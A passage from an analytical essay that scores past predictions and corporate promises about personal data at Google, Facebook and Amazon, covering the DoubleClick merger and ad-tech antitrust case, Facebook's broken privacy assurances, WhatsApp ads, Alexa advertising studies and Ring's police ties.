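Harbour and EPIC's forecast that Google would combine the two sets of data came true, eight and a half years after her dissent and a little over nine years after the complaint. It should count once in any tally, because they predicted the same thing. Harbour was less accurate about the method. As far as outsiders know, Google never needed to match IP addresses, because by 2016 huge numbers of people stayed signed in to a Google account on their phones and Google could ask them to agree. EPIC's other prediction, that Google would know more than any other company, can't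 be scored because companies don't publish what data they hold.

Whether Harbour's firewall would have prevented all this depends on how long it lasted. Google kept the datasets apart for more than eight years without one. A ten-year firewall would have expired in December 2017, delaying the change by at most 18 months if Google had gone ahead once it ended.

The Gmail signatories had put great faith in written promises, but Google's written promise about DoubleClick lasted just over nine years, not much longer than its unwritten assurance about Gmail, which lasted almost eight. Because the DoubleClick promise was in writing, ProPublica could show that Google had deleted it.

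### What happened to competition

Seventeen years after the FTC's decision, a federal court examined the business that Google had built from DoubleClick. The federal government and 17 states claimed that Google had monopolised three advertising technology markets and unlawfully tied its products together, according to FindLaw's *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in their favour on the tying claim and on two of the three markets.

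The first market is for publisher ad servers, the software websites use to decide which ads to show. Google's product is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). The second is for ad exchanges, where advertisers bid for the space. Google's product there is AdX, which grew out of the new exchange that Harbour had pointed to. The judge found that Google had tied the two products together for more than a decade. A website that wanted live bids from AdX had to use DFP, which made it hard for rival ad servers to win customers.

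This is close to the third danger that the FTC majority considered and dismissed. The majority was probably right that DoubleClick had no market power in 2007, but it wrongly predicted that Google was unlikely to be able to use its software to shut out competitors. The FTC did not act quickly either. The Justice Department brought the case in 2023, after the tying had gone on for years.

The majority can partly defend its decision by arguing that Google's later conduct caused the harm, not the purchase. Google (2025) made a similar point when it argued against a breakup in court, saying that its liability did not come from an unlawful merger. The Justice Department replied that Google's campaign centred on its combined control of DFP, AdX and its tool for advertisers, which began with the purchase of DoubleClick. The judge found that the purchase had helped Google become dominant but didn't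 rule that it was illegal in itself. The evidence therefore shows that four commissioners underestimated what Google could do with DoubleClick, but it doesn't prove that the FTC should have blocked the deal.

Harbour did better on competition, but she was only partly right. She was right about the tools for placing ads on other companies' websites. But she also asked whether any other firm could build a dataset of the same size, and Facebook built one from its own users' data. Google didn't come to dominate display advertising as a whole. In 2025 Meta's advertising revenue, almost none of it from search, was more than six times what Google earned from ads on other companies' sites and apps. Google did strengthen its hold on search, and in 2024 another federal judge ruled that it was a monopolist there too, but that ruling was about its payments to companies such as Apple to be the default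 search engine. Harbour's reason for expecting Google to strengthen its hold, that DoubleClick's data would put it out of its search rivals' reach, played little part.

#### The remedy

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused the government's request to break up Google's ad business. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported that her two-page order rejected a forced sale of AdX, publication of the code that decides DFP's final auction, and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. In an opinion unsealed two weeks later, she called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

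She ordered Google to change how its tools treat rivals. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) explains that AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers, and that both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source system for running ad auctions. The court also banned Google from favouring itself in bidding and required it to share some data with others. Google told Marketing Brew it was "very pleased" to have avoided a breakup (*Google won't have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case*). The government also called the result a victory, but it might still appeal against the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

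Nearly 19 years after Harbour proposed limits on how Google could combine its data with DoubleClick's, a court has imposed limits on the business, but their purpose is to protect competing ad companies. The people whose browsing Google records were not customers in any of the markets at issue. Harbour complained about this gap in 2007.

### The scores

For the last two rows, the lag runs to the first known event that proved the claim wrong. Where only the latest possible start date is known, the table gives the longest possible lag.

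| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines funded by ads will be biased towards advertisers | Brin and Page | 1998 | Cannot be scored | – |
| They will favour friendly companies over competitors | Brin and Page | 1998 | Came true | About 10 years |
| Google will scan Gmail to choose ads | World Privacy Forum and others | April 2004 | Came true, but Google had announced it | None |
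| Google will link Gmail data with search data | Same | April 2004 | Came true | 7 years 11 months |
| Linking Europeans' data will break European law | Same | April 2004 | Came true | 9 years 9 months |
| Google will scan mail for law enforcement | Same | April 2004 | Came true in part | About 10 years |
| Many other companies will scan mail | Same | April 2004 | Came true in part | About 7 years |
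| Governments will have mail scanned | Same | April 2004 | Came true, according to press reports | About 11 years |
| Google will profit from stored mail | Same | April 2004 | Came true, until 2017 | At most 10 years |
| Google will know more about people online than any other company | EPIC and others | April 2007 | Cannot be scored | – |
| Google will combine its data with DoubleClick's | EPIC and others; Harbour | April 2007; December 2007 | Came true | 9 years 2 months; 8 years 6 months |
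| Search and display advertising will tip to Google | Harbour | December 2007 | Came true in part | At most 7 years 4 months |
| Google is unlikely to be able to use DoubleClick to shut out competitors | FTC majority | December 2007 | Did not come true | At most 7 years 4 months |
| Google will target DoubleClick's ads only with information that doesn't identify people | Google (a promise) | 2007 | Did not come true | About 9 years |

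## Did Facebook keep its promises about personal data?

Facebook's critics could often point to promises the company had already made, because it had used privacy to set itself apart, while Google's early critics mostly had to guess what Google would do with its data. When Facebook opened in 2004, its main rival, MySpace, let anyone read a new member's profile by default. Facebook showed it only to the member's friends and people at the same university. Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, argues that this did a lot to help Facebook overtake MySpace. She also quotes Facebook's December 2004 privacy policy, which stated that the company "will not use cookies to collect private information from any user".

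A statement that Facebook "will not" do something is a promise on any reasonable reading. Much of what Facebook told reporters was in the present tense, and "We don't do this" describes a practice that a company may later change. Some people think it is unfair to hold a start-up to either kind of statement, and the objection has some force for the present-tense ones. Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019) reviews Srinivasan's paper from the perspective of an early Facebook user who didn't read the company's statements as promises.

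### Beacon

On 6 November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which showed people's activity on other companies' websites to their Facebook friends. When someone rented a film from Blockbuster, one of the first partners, a small box on Blockbuster's site offered to share the rental on Facebook. Facebook treated anyone who didn't click "No, Thanks" as having agreed, so if people overlooked the box, Facebook told all their friends about the film.

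A *New York Times* reporter asked Chamath Palihapitiya, a Facebook vice president, whether the company still received the details of a purchase if the buyer declined to share it. He answered, "Absolutely not." Within hours, the security researcher Stefan Berteau showed that this was wrong. When a user saved a recipe on the cooking site Epicurious and declined to share it, the browser still sent Facebook a record of it. Facebook's Beacon program also sent the company data about people who had logged out or never had an account. Facebook confirmed the findings a few days later.

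About 50,000 people signed a petition against Beacon, and the online shop Overstock pulled out of it. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised that December in *Announcement* (2007). Facebook had already changed Beacon to share only what people explicitly approved, and he now let them turn it off. He promised not to store the actions of people who did, "even when partners send them to Facebook", which meant Facebook would still receive the data. In September 2009, Facebook agreed to close Beacon as part of a $9.5 million settlement, according to AP's *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (2009).

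The cookie promise had lasted less than three years. Randall Rothenberg, who ran the online advertising industry's trade association, still found the episode reassuring, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that consumers had proved better at policing the internet than federal regulators ever would be.

### Votes and defaults

In February 2009 Facebook announced that its users would vote on future changes to its main policies. Zuckerberg said this meant "we can't just put in a new terms of service without everyone's permission". The small print made a vote binding only if 30% of users took part.

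In late 2012 Facebook asked users to vote on a proposal to abolish user votes. About 589,000 people took part, and 88% of them voted against the changes. Facebook had over a billion users by then, so a binding result would have needed more than 300 million voters, or roughly 500 times as many. Facebook went ahead with the changes. It had followed its own rules, but those rules had never come close to giving users the veto Zuckerberg had described.

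Meanwhile, Facebook had changed what strangers could see. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, put excerpts from the company's successive privacy policies side by side. Around 2005, Facebook told members that nobody outside the groups they had chosen would see their personal information. In December 2009 it made some information public for every member, including their name, photo, gender, list of friends and the pages they followed, and removed the settings for hiding it. A list of friends can reveal a lot, so someone who hadn't told their family they were gay, for example, might have had good reason to hide theirs.

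EPIC, which had opposed the DoubleClick purchase, complained to the FTC on 17 December 2009 and again four weeks later, according to its *FTC Facebook Settlement*. In May 2010 Facebook restored some of the controls, including the one for friend lists.

The FTC took until November 2011 to act on the complaints from EPIC and other groups, when it accused Facebook of deceiving its users. Its eight counts covered much more than the new defaults. For example, it alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and that posts limited to "Friends Only" were still exposed to the apps that users' friends used. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement required it, for 20 years, to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to pay for outside audits every two years. The order became final in August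 2012. Facebook could have withdrawn most of its earlier promises at will, but the order was binding, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation.

### The Like button

In April 2010 Facebook released a Like button and other tools for websites, and more than 50,000 sites added at least one of them within a week. The button lets Facebook track people from site to site, as an ad network does, even if they never click it. But an ad network learns only that a particular browser is reading about bankruptcy, while Facebook usually knows the reader's name.

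Journalists and researchers asked about this repeatedly, and Facebook repeatedly reassured them:

- In June 2010 a spokesman told CNET that Facebook did not use the data for advertising. That month ten privacy groups, among them the ACLU of Northern California, asked Zuckerberg not to keep data about people who saw a button without using it.
- In November 2010 the Dutch researcher Arnold Roosendaal showed that the buttons also tracked people with no Facebook account. Facebook called this a bug.
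- In May 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* confirmed that the buttons collected data without a click. Facebook's chief technology officer replied, "We don't use them for tracking and they're not intended for tracking."
- In September 2011 the Australian blogger Nik Cubrilovic showed that the tracking continued after people logged out. Facebook promised a fix and said that it deleted or anonymised the data within 90 days.

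The blogger Michael Arrington then found a Facebook patent application for a way to track its users on other websites. This was weak evidence of a plan, since companies patent many things they never build, but Arrington was right to worry. On 12 June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's activity on other websites and apps to choose the ads it showed them. Lorenzetti (2014), in *Facebook is now, officially, following you around the Internet*, repeats Facebook's example of someone who looks up televisions elsewhere and then sees ads for televisions on Facebook.

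Facebook defended this by saying that many companies already did it and that people could refuse. It also added a tool that showed people why they were seeing an ad and let them change the interests behind it. Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, told AFP (2014) that this was "a big step forward" in giving people control. But Facebook had no opt-out setting of its own and sent people to an advertising industry website, while Twitter and Pinterest let their users opt out directly, according to a ProPublica timeline that GBH (2014) republished.

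I think it is too lenient to excuse Facebook because its assurances were in the present tense and so, read strictly, promised nothing about 2014. For four years it gave the same answer to people who plainly wanted to know what it would do with the buttons, and websites kept installing them. Srinivasan points out that publishers had a particular reason to feel misled, because Facebook could now offer advertisers the *Wall Street Journal*'s readers for less than the *Journal* charged.

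Rothenberg's theory also held up badly. Facebook's tracking on other websites caused an uproar in 2007, and the company retreated within a month. In 2014 it went much further and did not retreat. Srinivasan attributes this to the disappearance of Facebook's rivals.

Facebook did become stricter in other ways that spring. In April 2014 it said it would stop letting apps collect data about their users' friends, and in May it changed the default audience for new members' posts from everyone to friends. This fits the incentive described in the first section, since Facebook was gathering more data itself while letting fewer outsiders have it.

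*Did You Really Agree to That?* (2015), by Jennifer Shore and Jill Steinman, scored Facebook's privacy policies from 2005 to 2015 on 33 measures of privacy protection and openness, each on a scale of 0 to 4. Scores fell on 22 of the 33. This is good evidence that the written protections got weaker, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of scandals. But the study scored only the text of the policies, and Facebook's practice sometimes differed. During the Beacon affair, for example, the policy said that Facebook used cookies to confirm that people were logged in, so a score based on the policy alone would have been too high. The count of 22 also doesn't distinguish a fall of one point from a fall of four.

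### Quizzes and Cambridge Analytica

In 2009 Facebook was full of quizzes by outside developers, such as ones that told you which cartoon character you resembled. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned about them that June. Conley (2009) explained in *Quiz*, itself a quiz, that the developer of a Facebook quiz could collect the profile of anyone who took it and information from their friends' profiles. Facebook's rules limited what developers could do with the data. But anyone with a Facebook account could be a developer, even under an anonymous email address, so the data "could easily be abused, sold, or released".

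In August the ACLU of Northern California released an app that showed people what data a quiz could access about them and their friends, and more than 35,000 people used it in about a week. The group asked Facebook to let each person decide whether apps could access their data, instead of leaving it to their friends. It also warned that developers who ignored the rules could sell the data or give it to the government. Facebook had just promised Canada's privacy commissioner improvements, but it kept letting apps collect friends' data.

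In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher in Britain, did what the ACLU had described. His company paid about 270,000 people to take a personality quiz and also collected data about all their friends. Conley (2018), in *After the Facebook Privacy Debacle, It's Time for Clear Steps*, puts the total at 50 million Americans, or about 185 for every person who agreed to take the quiz. Facebook soon raised the estimate to as many as 87 million people worldwide. Kogan's company passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used it to build psychological profiles and worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

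When the story became front-page news in March 2018, plenty of people said they had seen it coming. The Next Web's *We forced 9 privacy experts to say "I told you so"* (2018) collected statements from several of them, mostly about surveillance or advertising in general. The ACLU had a much better claim to have predicted it. In 2009 it named the kind of app, the access to data through friends, the lack of screening and the likelihood that developers would break the rules. It wrote "could", but it was campaigning for Facebook to change its settings, so it is fair to read the warning as a forecast, which came true about five years later. The ACLU didn't mention elections, and whether the profiles changed any votes is a separate question.

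The warning about governments came partly true. In 2016 the ACLU found that Geofeedia, which sold monitoring tools to police, had used its developer access to watch Black Lives Matter activists. But Geofeedia mostly gathered public posts, a different kind of data from what the quizzes collected.

Zuckerberg told Congress that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook, and that Facebook had not broken the FTC's order. Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission* adds that Facebook had asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data in 2015 but seemed to have no way of checking that it had. Facebook was deceived, but it had also designed a system in which 270,000 people could give away the data of 50 million, and critics had warned it about that design in 2009.

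#### The second FTC order

The FTC also accused Facebook of breaking the order, and in July 2019 it announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle the charges. According to the FTC (2019), only four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy settings page telling people that their friends' apps could see their data, even though the apps still could. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, but the FTC alleged that some developers kept it until at least June 2018.

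The FTC also alleged that Facebook asked for people's phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising, which made those people easier to target. This case is smaller than Cambridge Analytica, but it is a more direct example of surveillance for profit.

The penalty was by far the largest any company had paid over privacy. It equaled 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or about 33 days' worth. Under the new order, which also runs for 20 years, Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Apart from a ban on using phone numbers collected for security to target ads, the order did little to limit the targeting that produced most of Facebook's revenue.

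### WhatsApp

WhatsApp is the clearest test in this section because its founders had published their objections to advertising, critics gave a specific warning when Facebook bought it, and the public could see what Facebook did next.

Jan Koum and Brian Acton started WhatsApp in 2009 after leaving Yahoo, and charged $1 a year after a free first year. In a 2012 post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Koum explained why they charged users. He wrote that at any company that sells ads, many of the engineers spend their days "writing better code to collect all your personal data".

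Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014 for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders told users they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Jim Goetz, an investor in the company, wrote that Facebook had assured the founders it would keep the service free of ads. When people worried that their data would go to Facebook, co-founder Jan Koum replied that he had built WhatsApp around "knowing as little about you as possible". Silicon UK quotes him as saying that if the deal had meant "we had to change our values, we wouldn't have done it".

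In March 2014 the privacy groups EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy asked the FTC to block Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp unless WhatsApp's users were properly protected. They warned that Facebook routinely absorbed the data of companies it bought. The FTC let the sale go ahead, but wrote that if WhatsApp failed to honour its promises, both companies could be breaking the law. EPIC's *In re: WhatsApp* records what happened next in the case.

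#### Sharing data with Facebook

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start sharing users' phone numbers and some information about how they used the app with Facebook, partly to improve the ads they saw there. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having this data used for ads. In *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, Griffin (2016) compared the decision with the founders' 2012 post to explain why people were so angry. EPIC's warning came true in two years and five months, much sooner than most of the warnings about Google.

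The change also contradicted what Facebook had told regulators. When the European Commission reviewed the purchase in 2014, Facebook said it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. Two years later it launched a service that did so, according to Reuters' *EU fines Facebook 110 million euros over WhatsApp deal* (2017). The Commission concluded that the matching had already been technically possible in 2014. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The Commission left the merger in place, and the fine was for misleading a regulator, not for breaking a promise to users.

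In January 2021 WhatsApp changed its terms again, and many users moved to rivals such as Signal and Telegram because they thought they had to accept more sharing with Facebook or leave. WhatsApp said the change affected only messages to businesses. It postponed the deadline for accepting the terms and later dropped its threat to limit the accounts of people who refused. That September Ireland's data protection regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for not being open enough about how it used people's data, including the data it exchanged with Facebook's other companies.

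#### Ads in the app

WhatsApp's founders, Brian Acton and Jan Koum, left Facebook in 2017 and 2018 respectively, after long arguments about ads and data sharing. Acton later told *Forbes* that he had suggested charging people for messages beyond a free allowance, and that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, had replied that it wouldn't scale. By his account, he told her she meant it wouldn't make as much money. Facebook shelved a plan for ads in WhatsApp in early 2020.

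WhatsApp introduced ads on 16 June 2025. They appear among the disappearing photos and videos in its "Status" feature, and businesses can also pay to promote their public channels. Both are in the Updates tab, which Meta said 1.5 billion people use every day. *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Meta responded that it had talked about the plan for years and that nothing would change for people who only send personal messages. WhatsApp told Ireland's regulator that the ads wouldn't reach the European Union before 2026.

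The two sides also disagree about the data used for the ads. *WhatsApp is getting ads using personal data from Instagram and Facebook* (2025), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, argues that combining data across these platforms without freely given consent is illegal in Europe. Meta said that it would mostly use data such as a person's city, language and the channels they follow, and would add data from Facebook and Instagram only for people who had linked their accounts. If Meta is right, most of what WhatsApp introduced in 2025 is a mild form of behavioural advertising, and the combining that noyb objects to applies only to those people.

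Meta has kept the most important promise about WhatsApp, to preserve the privacy of messages, and has improved that privacy. In April 2016, two years after the purchase, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. WhatsApp can't scan these messages to choose ads the way Google did with Gmail, although it can see messages that someone in the chat reports. The protection doesn't cover chats with Meta's AI assistant, which Meta began using to personalise ads in December 2025.

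Encryption also doesn't hide metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. NYU Stern's *As WhatsApp Evolves — Now With Ads — So Should the Rules* (2025) notes that WhatsApp collects a great deal of metadata and that its privacy policy lets it share this with Meta for showing ads. Meta has kept the promise of encryption, which technology enforces, but dropped the promises that depended on its own restraint. Because the ads do not interrupt conversations, it has also kept to the literal words of the founders' promise about ads, but anyone who had read Koum's 2012 post would have taken him to mean that WhatsApp would have no ads.

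### Oculus

Facebook made a similar promise when it bought the virtual-reality company Oculus in March 2014. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, assured worried customers on Reddit that they wouldn't need to log into Facebook every time they used the headset. In October 2020, Facebook began requiring new users to have a Facebook account. Luckey said that Facebook had approved his promises and that he had believed them. Facebook wanted a single login across its products. The requirement tied what users did in a headset to their real names and Facebook records. After complaints, Meta replaced it in August 2022 with a requirement for a separate Meta account, which people didn't have to link to Facebook.

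### The scores

The table scores broken promises the same way as Google's promise about DoubleClick. For the Like button, it counts a present-tense assurance as a promise.

| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook will not use cookies to collect private information | Facebook (a promise) | December 2004 | Did not come true | 2 years 10 months |
| Only groups that members choose will see their information | Facebook (a promise) | About 2005 | Did not come true | About 4 years |
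| Facebook will not change its terms without users' permission | Facebook (a promise) | February 2009 | Did not come true | 3 years 10 months |
| Developers will misuse or pass on data about quiz takers' friends | ACLU | June 2009 | Came true | About 5 years |
| Developers will hand users' data to governments | ACLU of Northern California | August 2009 | Came true in part | About 7 years |
| Facebook will not use Like-button data for ads | Facebook (reworded) | June 2010 | Did not come true | 4 years |
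| Facebook will not mislead users about privacy | Facebook (a binding commitment) | August 2012 | Did not come true, according to the FTC | 4 months |
| Facebook will keep WhatsApp free of ads | Facebook, according to Goetz (a promise) | February 2014 | Did not come true | 11 years 4 months |
| Ads will not interrupt WhatsApp conversations | WhatsApp's founders (a promise) | February 2014 | Came true so far | – |
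| Facebook will absorb WhatsApp users' data | EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy | March 2014 | Came true | 2 years 5 months |
| Oculus users will not need to log into Facebook | Luckey (a promise) | March 2014 | Did not come true, until Meta relented in 2022 | 6 years 7 months |
| Only the people in a WhatsApp conversation will be able to read it | WhatsApp (a promise) | April 2016 | Came true so far, except for reported messages | – |

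## What did people expect of Amazon, and what happened?

People first objected to Amazon's use of personal data in 2000, when it was only a shop. They feared that it would sell its customer list. That summer, a failed online toy shop called Toysmart had tried to sell its own list despite promising never to share it. Amazon was also losing money when it rewrote its privacy policy.

### The protest of 2000

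Under its old policy, Amazon did not "sell, trade, or rent" personal information. It reserved the right to start doing so, but customers could refuse in advance by emailing never@amazon.com. Under the new policy, announced on 31 August 2000, customer information would generally go to the buyer if Amazon sold part of its business (News On 6, *Amazon policy lessens privacy, consumer groups say*, 2000). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said the company had tried to cover "those things we could imagine possibly happening in the future" (Amazon, 2000).

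EPIC had sold books through Amazon since 1996. It cut ties on 13 September 2000 because it thought Amazon could no longer guarantee that customers' information would not reach other companies. Junkbusters, another privacy group, left too, according to E-Commerce Times' *Privacy Watchdogs Blast Amazon*. An Amazon spokesman told IT World Canada that EPIC was one of almost 500,000 such partners and that Amazon respected its decision.

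The two groups then asked the FTC to investigate. The FTC (2001) staff replied that Amazon had probably not broken the law. Amazon had told the staff that it had never sold, traded or rented any customer's information, and would not start without giving customers notice and a choice.

EPIC's warning was about what Amazon could no longer guarantee, but it can fairly be treated as a prediction because EPIC gave up its bookshop and went to a regulator over the issue. No public evidence shows that the prediction came true. Amazon still states in its privacy notice that it is "not in the business of selling our customers' personal information to others."

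One customer's complaint came closer to what Amazon later did. In *Why I stopped shopping at Amazon.com*, the readability consultant Mark Hochhauser (2000) objected that Amazon recorded every product search, which let it build a profile of what he was looking for as well as what he bought. He was complaining about an existing practice, not forecasting an advertising business, but product searches are now central to Amazon's advertising. EPIC and Junkbusters expected Amazon to profit by passing its records to others, when it had more to gain by keeping them and charging advertisers to reach its customers.

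### How much of Amazon is an advertising company?

Amazon began reporting its advertising revenue separately in its 2021 accounts, with figures back to 2019:

| Year | Advertising revenue | Share of all sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $12.6 billion | 4.5% |
| 2020 | $19.8 billion | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $31.2 billion | 6.6% |
| 2022 | $37.7 billion | 7.3% |
| 2023 | $46.9 billion | 8.2% |
| 2024 | $56.2 billion | 8.8% |
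| 2025 | $68.6 billion | 9.6% |

Amazon's advertising revenue grew more than fivefold in six years, while its total sales grew about two and a half times. Advertising revenue passed $70 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, according to Amazon (2026).

Much of this money comes from sellers who pay to appear near the top of Amazon's search results. These ads are contextual, so Amazon could still sell them if it deleted its customer records. It relies on the records more for ads outside its search results, where it uses them to pick out people who recently shopped for, say, shoes. It can also tell the advertiser whether the people who saw an ad went on to buy.

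Since January 2024, Amazon has also shown ads on its streaming service, Prime Video, to American subscribers who don't pay an extra $2.99 a month. These viewers already pay for their membership, so subscription income did not stop Amazon from showing them ads.

By revenue, Amazon is still a retailer and cloud computing company that sells ad space. Like the bookshop in the first section, it charges for prominent places but takes in more from its other sales. Advertising probably makes up a larger share of profit than of revenue, because an ad costs far less to deliver than a parcel. Amazon doesn't publish its profit from ads. If it kept half of its 2024 advertising revenue, that would be $28 billion, or about 41% of the company's operating profit that year. Even then, only part of the $28 billion would depend on records of individuals. Amazon therefore contains a surveillance business, but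 the company as a whole does not meet the definition.

### Do smart speakers listen to conversations to choose ads?

In November 2014 Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa. Its microphones stay on, but the device is supposed to listen for a wake word such as "Alexa" and send sound to Amazon only after hearing it. In July 2015 EPIC asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate whether "always on" household devices were illegally recording private conversations. Many people now believe that smart speakers secretly record what they say at home and use it to choose ads.

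#### Recording

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested whether smart speakers record all the time. They played 134 hours of television shows to seven speakers, four of them Amazon's, and filmed the lights that show when a speaker is active. They also captured the speakers' internet traffic to check whether any speaker was constantly sending out sound.

The researchers found no evidence of constant recording, but the speakers often activated by mistake. A second-generation Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour, for phrases such as "head coach" and "pickle". At that rate, a television on for five hours a day would cause two accidental recordings a day. One in ten of this speaker's accidental activations lasted at least eight seconds. Almost all the activations the researchers saw also sent sound to the company's computers.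 Amazon showed users these recordings in their accounts.

EPIC's concern was therefore partly justified. In May 2018, for example, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon said the device had misheard background talk as a series of commands.

#### Advertising

*Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) tested whether using Alexa affects ads. The researchers set up nine Echos, each with its own Amazon account and a different interest, such as fashion or pets. For each interest, they installed 50 voice apps, which Amazon calls skills, and spoke to them. A tenth account had an Echo but used no skills. They then visited the same websites while signed in to each account, choosing sites where advertisers' bids for ad space are visible in the browser.

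Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers talked to the skills, the median bid for eight of the nine accounts was at least twice that for the tenth account, and the difference was statistically significant for six. Amazon's files on the fashion account listed fashion as an advertising interest. An ad for a Dyson vacuum cleaner appeared only on the smart-home account, which had used a Dyson skill.

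Amazon's policies had not clearly disclosed this use of Alexa. After the researchers published their findings, Amazon updated its Alexa pages to mention it. The researchers also noted that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target ads, although it had patented the idea.

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) tested which requests to Alexa led Amazon to assign users advertising interests. The researchers created ten Amazon accounts for each of seven interests and gave Alexa either general questions or shopping commands, such as adding a product to a list. They then asked Amazon for its data on each account. The shopping commands produced the expected advertising interest every time, after 7.7 days on average, while the questions never did. Making the same requests on Amazon's website worked equally well.

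Neither study tested whether overheard conversations affect ads, but it would be odd for Amazon to use them while ignoring the questions people deliberately ask Alexa. Both studies predate Alexa+, the generative AI version that Amazon announced in 2025, and Amazon may now use people's questions differently.

People who believed their devices were secretly listening could point to the American media company Cox Media Group, which sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening" that supposedly picked up conversations through people's devices. Quartz (2026) reported that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a higher price. In May 2026 the three firms agreed to pay $930,000 to settle charges of deceiving their customers, according to the FTC (2026). The FTC said the service would have been illegal even if it had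 worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

### What Amazon kept from Alexa

The best-documented problem with Alexa recordings is how long Amazon kept them. In 2019 the Center for Digital Democracy and other groups complained to the FTC that Amazon was breaking children's privacy law. According to EPIC (2023), more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely.

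In May 2023, four years after the complaint, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, equal to about 23 minutes of its sales that year. According to the FTC, the company must delete children's inactive profiles and may not use voice, location or children's data to improve its products after a customer asks it to delete that data. Amazon replied that it had consulted the FTC before launching its children's service, and that parents could delete recordings or choose not to keep any.

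In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let some users have Alexa process their requests on the device, without sending Amazon the audio. Only three Echo models offered it. Amazon said new AI features had to use the company's computers, according to The Washington Times (2025), and moved these users to a setting that deletes recordings after Alexa handles the request. KIRO 7 reported that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen the old setting.

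Amazon's explanation is plausible, since the large models behind such features are hard to run on a cheap speaker. But Amazon was also under commercial pressure. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Alexa lost $25 billion in the years up to 2021. The few people who had taken the most trouble to keep their recordings at home now had to trust Amazon's promise to delete them.

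### Ring and the police

Amazon bought Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, in 2018. By August 2019 more than 400 American police forces had agreements with Ring that let them ask owners for footage through its app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups warned that police could get video this way without a warrant.

In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that it had given Ring camera footage to police 11 times that year without the owner's consent, in what it considered emergencies. The warning came partly true, but 11 is a tiny number for a company with millions of cameras. Under the definition, this counts as handing over data rather than running a surveillance business, because Ring makes its money from cameras and subscriptions.

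A danger inside the company received less attention. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that in 2017, before Amazon owned Ring, one Ring employee had viewed thousands of videos of women in places such as their bedrooms and bathrooms. It also alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent and had protected accounts poorly, which let hackers take over cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds, and the FTC later sent 117,044 payments averaging about $48. Ring denied breaking the law and told PYMNTS (in *Amazon's Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*) that it had fixed the problems years before the FTC's inquiry.

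In January 2024 Ring closed the tool that police used to request footage, but it introduced a new one, Community Requests, in 2025. That October it announced a plan to connect Community Requests to Flock Safety, which sells camera systems to police. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) criticised the plan.

On 8 February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl ad for Search Party, a feature that uses participating owners' cameras to find lost dogs. Many viewers thought the same network could be used to find people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the technology could be abused, and Markey wrote to Amazon to object, according to KERO. Four days after the ad, Ring and Flock cancelled their plan, which had never taken effect.

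Ring said in a blog post, quoted in iHeart's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026), that the work with Flock would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) notes that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. The timing suggests that the protest mattered, but Ring has not confirmed this, so there isn't enough evidence to say that critics prevented the partnership.

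### The scores

The row on children's recordings treats an accusation about an existing practice as a claim that a regulator would later confirm or reject.

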